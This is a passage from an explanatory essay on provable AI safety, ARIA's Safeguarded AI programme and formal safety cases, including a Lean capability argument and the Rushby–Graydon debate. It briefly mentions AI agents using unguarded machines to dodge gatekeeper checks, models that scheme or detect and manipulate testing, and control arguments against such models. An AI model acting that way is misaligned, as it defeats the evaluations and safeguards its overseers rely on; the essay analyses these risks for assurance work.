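Their reply is somewhat persuasive, because an inspector who reads that the brakes slow the truck by at least 4 m/s every second can ask whether anyone has tested them in the wet. But this helps only if the world model is easier to check than the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the world model to the rules of chess, which are much simpler than a strategy for playing well. The comparison suits a truck in an aisle better than an AI system that advises millions of people, because the "rules" for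 that system would have to include how those people react.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He thinks ordinary software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at. He also thinks restricting AI to tools that only answer questions would not last, because anyone could write a loop that repeatedly asks the tool for the best next action and carries it out.

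Omohundro's answer is to put gatekeepers around the things an agent might attack or misuse, so that its actions have to pass a check no matter how it was built. This protects only the things that have a gatekeeper, so an agent that finds an unguarded machine can use it to avoid the checks.

### What cheaper proofs have changed

Omohundro's most testable reply was that AI systems would soon write the proofs. In 2024 he reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis show that AI systems have gone well beyond that level.

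This also strengthens the replies about designing for verification and proving limited properties. Engineers could always have designed more systems to be provable, but few had the resources to produce the proofs. If proofs take little work, it makes sense to simplify a design so that a proof exists, and a "limited" property can be proved for a much larger program than before.

Making proofs easier to produce does much less to answer the objections about the world. Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), an open letter to potential applicants for funding, that as the search for proofs scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

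Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also help with specifications by looking for cases where two candidates disagree. Given "the truck never crosses the line" and "the truck never touches a person", an AI system could point out a worker standing on the truck's side of the line. A person would still have to choose a specification, and neither specification would reveal the wet floor.

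### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should only act through gatekeepers. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams across the UK would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

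The programme has since changed, mainly because AI improved faster than its directors had expected. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled £18 million of planned funding for developing AI systems that could use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. The money went to the tools themselves, which are meant to help people and AI agents write world models and specifications and check proofs.

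ARIA later dropped a planned second phase of applications to physical systems but let the first-phase projects finish. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, the original plan had relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, and this had turned out to be wrong. According to the revised plan of May 2026, a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, refocused the programme on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

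ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, avoids many of Dickson's objections by restricting its claims to "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a system. The world model then mostly has to describe how code runs on a processor. Even for this, a precise description is not always available, because manufacturers typically describe a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

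The restriction also excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit misconfigured systems, tamper with suppliers' products or read secrets from a device's physical signals. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the damage.

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They are scheduled to run from September 2026 to November 2027, and their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The call sets out an eight-week cycle in which a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for review. ARIA includes the attackers because a specification may be incomplete and the assumptions behind a proof may fail in use.

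ARIA has not yet reported a finished demonstration of a gatekeeper controlling an AI system in a safety-critical setting. Among the earlier projects, one on pharmaceutical supply chains seems to have come closest to practical use. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and begun working with companies to test AI systems. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

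## Safety cases and the attempt to formalise them

Developers release their most capable AI systems without the kind of proof that Guaranteed Safe AI calls for. To justify a release, some write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and their use has since spread to fields such as car making, healthcare and high-rise building safety.

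*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three components of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot plan a cyberattack". Evidence is material such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The arguments are usually in ordinary language, so they have gaps, as informal proofs do.

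### How AI developers use them

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published outlines of particular arguments. An inability argument is meant to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. A control argument is meant to show that safeguards would stop a model that could do it, and a trustworthiness argument is meant to show that the model would not try.

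Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not, for example, help people build biological weapons or sabotage safety work. It doesn't prescribe a form for the argument, and Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting all of its industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The first came out in February 2026 and the second, 186 pages long, in August. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such company policies served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

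Lee and her colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national research agency CSIRO, propose a system for governments. Developers would build a safety case with one tool, an assessor would check it with another, and a public registry would store the approved version. They tried their approach on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

### A capability argument in four lines of Lean

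Suppose a company tests whether its model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, and then argues:

> The model failed every test. If it had the capability, it would have passed at least one. So it does not have the capability.

In Lean, the argument looks like this:

```
theorem lacks_capability (Capable Passed : Prop)
    (failed : ¬ Passed) (revealing : Capable → Passed) :
    ¬ Capable :=
  fun h => failed (revealing h)
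```

`Capable` means that the model has the capability, `Passed` means that it passed at least one test, and ¬ means "not". The premise `failed` is that the model passed no test, and the premise `revealing` is that a capable model would have passed one. The last line is the whole proof. It assumes that the model is capable and calls this assumption `h`. The premise `revealing` then implies that the model passed a test, which contradicts `failed`.

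The informal argument has 125 characters, including spaces, and the Lean version has 141, leaving out line breaks and indentation. So

D = 141 / 125 ≈ 1.1.

A D of 1.1 is well below the 3.7 for Landau's textbook, but a low D doesn't make the argument good. Suppose the company tested the model only on a server with no weaknesses. Even the best hacker would have failed, so `revealing` would be false and the argument would be worthless. Neither text would change, so D would still be 1.1.

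### How much depends on the tests

The company can support `failed` with its test records. Nearly all the doubt is about `revealing`. To see how much this matters, suppose the company thought before testing that there was a 20 per cent chance that the model had the capability, and suppose that a model without it always fails. The chance that the model has the capability even though it failed is then:

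| Chance that the tests would reveal the capability | Chance that the model has it anyway |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 0% | 20% |

A proof assistant can check this arithmetic, but somebody has to estimate the figure in the left column.

Arguments of this form can be good. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, gives the example of a woman who looks inside her garage, sees no car and concludes that there isn't one. We should accept her conclusion to the extent that her search was adequate. It is much harder to search for everything a language model can do than to search a garage.

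In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) list several ways that tests for cyberattack abilities could mislead. Attackers might train the model further on their own data. Average scores can hide what the model does at its best. Evaluators under pressure may choose unsuitable tasks. The model might also scheme. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

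The argument also can't be used once a model passes the tests. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since the real task may be harder than the test, but the company then needs a different argument that the risk is low.

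### Rushby's case for mechanised logic

Safety engineers debated whether to formalise safety cases long before anyone wrote one for a language model. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, is the best-known advocate of formalising them. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), he distinguishes logic doubt, about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from epistemic doubt, about whether we know enough about the system and its surroundings. He argues that software can largely remove logic doubt, so people can spend their time on the premises. Where a step rests on judgement, the formal version would use a rule equivalent to "because an expert says so" and attach the expert's reasons as a comment.

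*Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) translates a six-paragraph safety case for a control system with three hazards into the proof assistant PVS. According to the last paragraph of the case, the developers built two protection systems to certain quality standards. While translating it, Rushby noticed that nothing connected this paragraph to the rest of the case, so he had to add a premise explaining what the standards had to do with the hazards.

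The prose has about 1,800 characters and the PVS text he prints has about 730, which gives a factor of 0.4. He leaves out some declarations and the treatment of one hazard, but the factor is low mainly because the formal text reduces a whole safety analysis to a single assumption and omits the reasons for believing its premises.

PVS accepted the proof that the system was safe. Rushby then imagines a reviewer who worries that both protection systems might fail at once, which the case had not covered. He adds this as a fourth hazard, with a premise that the two systems together handle it. The premise can be switched off, and when the reviewer does so, the proof fails. The developers add evidence, as another premise, that a similar system worked elsewhere, and the proof succeeds until the reviewer switches that premise off too. Finally, they all agree to assume that at least one of the two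 premises holds, and PVS accepts the proof again.

The switches make it easy to see which premises the conclusion depends on. But PVS had accepted the case before anyone mentioned a joint failure, because one premise was that the three hazards were the only ones. Rushby expects it to be much harder to show that a list of hazards is complete than to check the items on it.

### Graydon's objection

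Patrick Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising safety, security or similar arguments. None gave substantial evidence that formalisation helps, or even that the errors it could catch are common. According to Graydon, only Rushby acknowledged that the benefit is a hypothesis that needs testing.

Both men cite a study by William Greenwell and colleagues, who found faulty reasoning in all three of the industrial safety cases they examined. Two reviewers read each case and noticed considerably different flaws. Rushby concludes that human review isn't very reliable and that software could make it more precise. Graydon looks at what the flaws were:

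| Flaw | Instances |
|---|---|
| Reasons that do not suit the claim | 16 |
| Ambiguous language | 10 |
| Missing key evidence | 5 |
| Irrelevant material that distracts the reader | 5 |
| Generalising too hastily | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 |
| Assuming that the whole has a property because each part does | 2 |

None of these is strictly an error of logical form. A proof checker can prevent a writer from drawing an invalid conclusion from formal premises, but the writer can still add a false rule, such as "if the code has passed its unit tests, it meets its deadlines". Graydon also gives a short program that derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river, because it is a bank and banks are next to rivers.

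The capability argument could contain the same mistake. In `revealing`, "capable" might mean that the model can carry out an attack without help, while readers take the conclusion that the model is not capable to mean that it can't carry one out even with an attacker's tools. Lean would accept the proof because the same symbol, `Capable`, is used for both meanings.

A recent AI safety argument had the kind of gap that Rushby hopes to expose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the claim that a model cannot cause harm by scheming if it lacks stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). The argument didn't show that every route to harm requires both. The reviewers noticed this while comparing the argument with earlier safety work. A proof assistant would also have exposed the gap, by rejecting the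 inference until someone added the missing premise. The full safety case closes the gap by considering the routes to harm separately and adding safeguards.

Graydon also worries that fewer people can read a formal argument. Managers and mechanical engineers need to understand a safety case too, and many have never studied formal logic. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), seven participants said a clear structure helps developers and safety assessors communicate. Even Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), who build machine-checked safety cases, accept that people are the main audience.

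AI systems have since greatly reduced the effort of formalising arguments, which weakens any objection based on that effort but not Graydon's point about the flaws in the table.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Graydon proposed experiments to settle the question. In the first, one group of volunteers would check a safety argument for every kind of flaw, while a second group would leave errors of logical form to a computer. The researchers would compare how long the groups took and count the formal errors the first group missed. In another, people from different professions would read either a formal or an informal version of an argument, and the researchers would measure how quickly they read it and how well they understood it.

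Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, proposed an experiment on a related question, whether formalising a system's requirements reduces errors in them. Many case studies report that formalising uncovers errors, but a team that formalises its requirements also rewrites them, spends more time on them and often brings in experts, any of which could explain the result. A fair test would need a control group that rewrites the requirements in plain language with equal effort and expertise.

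Neither proposal seems to have led to a published result, so there are no figures for how many more flaws reviewers find in a formalised safety case. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of the field, still described the disagreement between Rushby and Graydon as unresolved.

### Recording doubts

Most steps in a safety case are not deductions, so safety engineers have other ways of dealing with gaps. One is to write down every known reason for doubt, called a defeater, and try to answer it. This is part of Assurance 2.0, a method Rushby later developed with Robin Bloomfield. Its users make the argument as deductive as possible, look for doubts about the premises, and then decide whether the unanswered doubts are acceptable.

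Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up claim that a company could detect a new type of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. The evidence includes a successful drill of the emergency procedure. One recorded doubt is that staff might not follow the procedure under real pressure. The company could address this doubt with, for example, an unannounced drill.

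Some engineers score a safety case by the number of doubts they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that this score doesn't specify how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. A developer who has resolved 8 out of 10 doubts could get to 98 out of 100 by adding and resolving 90 trivial ones, even if the two that remain are serious.

The method also can't deal with doubts that nobody has thought of, and many developers may not record any doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that a search for examples often turned up published safety cases that mentioned none.

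### Putting a number on confidence

Another approach is to estimate the probability that each part of the argument is right and combine the estimates. Barrett and colleagues did this for a fragment of a cyberattack argument with seven parts, all of which have to hold. If the parts are independent, the overall probability is the product of their probabilities. To reach 95 per cent overall, each part needs a probability of 99.3 per cent, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If each part had 95 per cent, the overall probability would be 70 per cent. A full safety case has many more parts, and 100 parts at 99.3 per cent each would give about 50 per cent.

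Separate arguments for the same claim can increase confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, there is a 1 per cent chance that both fail. But if both rely on the same faulty tests, they may fail together.

The individual estimates are hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to act as a panel of experts, showed them summaries of one another's answers and let them revise their estimates. The panel put the chance that attackers' own data would undermine the tests at 73 per cent, and the chance that a model would scheme at 19 per cent. Repeating the procedure ten times gave similar results, which the researchers regard as an advantage. But copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

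Practitioners are sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. Graydon and Michael Holloway found that methods for quantifying confidence can give implausible results. They examined 12 methods, according to slides by Rushby (2017). Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the overall figure only for comparisons, such as deciding which part of an argument to strengthen next.

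### Asking outsiders

A company that writes a safety case for its own product wants to conclude that the product is safe, and this can bias its reasoning. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend having other people look for flaws, much as a court hears both a defence lawyer and a prosecutor. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch a missile by accident.

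Outside reviewers have also found problems in AI companies' arguments. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The independent evaluator METR read the report and some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An inadequate argument gives readers little reason to accept its conclusion, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

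Reviewers usually know less about a system than its developers do, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that reviewers who have to search for the argument may mainly check how the case is presented. The referees of the Kepler proof at least had access to everything they needed.

A company may also have some control over whether a review takes place. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but it requires an outside review only when two conditions are met: the report covers models that have crossed a high threshold for automating AI research, and its public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. In other cases, a trust that helps oversee the company can request a review. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request one for the August report.

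Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They think AI developers risk this by writing the case after building the model and relying on tests that found nothing wrong. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe mainly because of how they designed it, and testing is only one part of the case. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training and keep updating it while the model is in use.

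The August report shows why a safety case needs updating. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. As with the truck on the wet floor, a formal proof that assumed the filters were running on those conversations would have remained valid during that period, even though the assumption was false.
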